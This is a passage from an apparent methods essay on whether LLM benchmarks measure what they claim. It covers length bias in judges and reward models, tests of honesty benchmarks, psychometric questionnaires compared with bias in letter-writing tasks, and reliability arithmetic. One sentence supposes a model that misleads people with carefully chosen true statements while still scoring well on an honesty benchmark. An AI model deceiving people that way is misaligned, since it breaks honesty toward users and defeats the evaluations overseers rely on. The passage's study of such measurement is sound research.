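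**Models built to differ in one trait.** Correlations across existing models can't separate traits that always occur together. In the honesty example, length and score match perfectly across the five models, so no statistical adjustment to those five averages could show whether the raters responded to length or honesty. A researcher could test this by making two versions of one model. One would give false answers to a fifth of the questions, at the same length and in the same style. The other would give the original answers with 100 words of padding.

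| Change to the model | Expected if the benchmark measures honesty | Expected if it measures length |
|---|---|---|
| More false answers, same length | Score falls | No change |
| Same answers, more padding | No change | Score rises |

Usami and colleagues did something similar with single responses when they added one required point and checked whether the judge detected it. This is harder with whole models, because training a model to lie may also change its tone or accuracy. Passing the test shows only that the benchmark detects this kind of dishonesty, and a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements might still score highly.

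A quick check is to test whether scores rise with response length. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between response length and score. GPT-5's responses were two to four times as long as those of the models trained for the task, but didn't score higher. This is reasonable evidence against a simple preference for long answers, though it doesn't rule out other preferences.

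Where length does matter, trying to remove its effect can also remove real information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score responses during language model training, on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The table shows how often two of them preferred the correct solution.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Average |
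|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, original | 49.5% | 83.7% | 66.6% |
| DeBERTa, corrected for length | 45.8% | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, original | 81.2% | 56.2% | 68.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, corrected for length | 81.9% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

Before the correction, the two reward models were about equally accurate but had opposite biases. The correction clearly improved the Llama model. It also removed DeBERTa's bias, but left that model no better than guessing. A model that judged only by length would have averaged 50% before the correction, because its preference would have helped in one column as much as it hurt in the other. DeBERTa's 66.6% therefore included some real ability to recognise correct solutions, which the correction removed along with the bias. For this reason, a length control itself needs to be checked against known answers.

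**Behaviour in use.** The most direct check of validity is whether the score predicts what people want to know about a model. *Gold vs. Translation* reports a 2025 finding that high scores on medical exam benchmarks didn't predict how well models worked with real clinical records.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared several of these checks on the same tests. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, which ask how much the respondent agrees with various statements. The answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the statements, but much less stable when they reversed the order of the answer options. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

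Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, the correlation between sexism and racism scores was 0.47. Jung and colleagues take this pattern as evidence of convergent validity, but with 17 models, the 95% interval for the sexism–racism correlation runs from about 0 to nearly 0.8.

They then had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models with lower sexism and racism scores on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women were full of words like "warm" and "generous", which can hurt an applicant for a management job. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women may trigger safety training that an ordinary request for a letter doesn't. The questionnaires may therefore measure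 how well a model recognises sexist statements it should reject.

The behavioural tests need validating too. Each trait had only one kind of task, and the sexism measure counted stereotypical words, which is a crude way to judge a letter. But someone who wants to use a model to write reference letters learns more from an imperfect test of that task than from a questionnaire that gives the opposite result.

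### Why separation still matters

However, if models really differ in honesty and a benchmark can't separate them, the benchmark can't be valid for ranking them by honesty, however well it defines the trait and however good its questions are. The attenuation formula leads to the same conclusion, because when reliability is zero, the ceiling on validity is also zero.

The reply holds only if the models really differ. If they are equally honest, a good benchmark should not separate them, and a test against a fixed standard can be valid even if every model passes. If the models do differ, a benchmark must separate them to rank them validly, but one that separates them more isn't always better.

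Suppose one honesty benchmark has a reliability of 0.50, and its true scores correlate at 0.9 with honesty. Another has a reliability of 0.97 but mostly rewards length, so its true scores correlate at 0.3 with honesty. Multiplying each correlation by the square root of the reliability gives the correlation between measured scores and honesty, which is 0.64 for the first benchmark and 0.30 for the second. Their separation ratios are 1.0 and 5.7, so choosing by separation would favor the second benchmark, even though it measures honesty less well.

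The noisy benchmark is also easier to improve. If its noise comes from the choice of items, four times as many items would raise both its reliability and its correlation with honesty to 0.80. Adding items to the other benchmark could not raise its correlation with honesty above 0.3.
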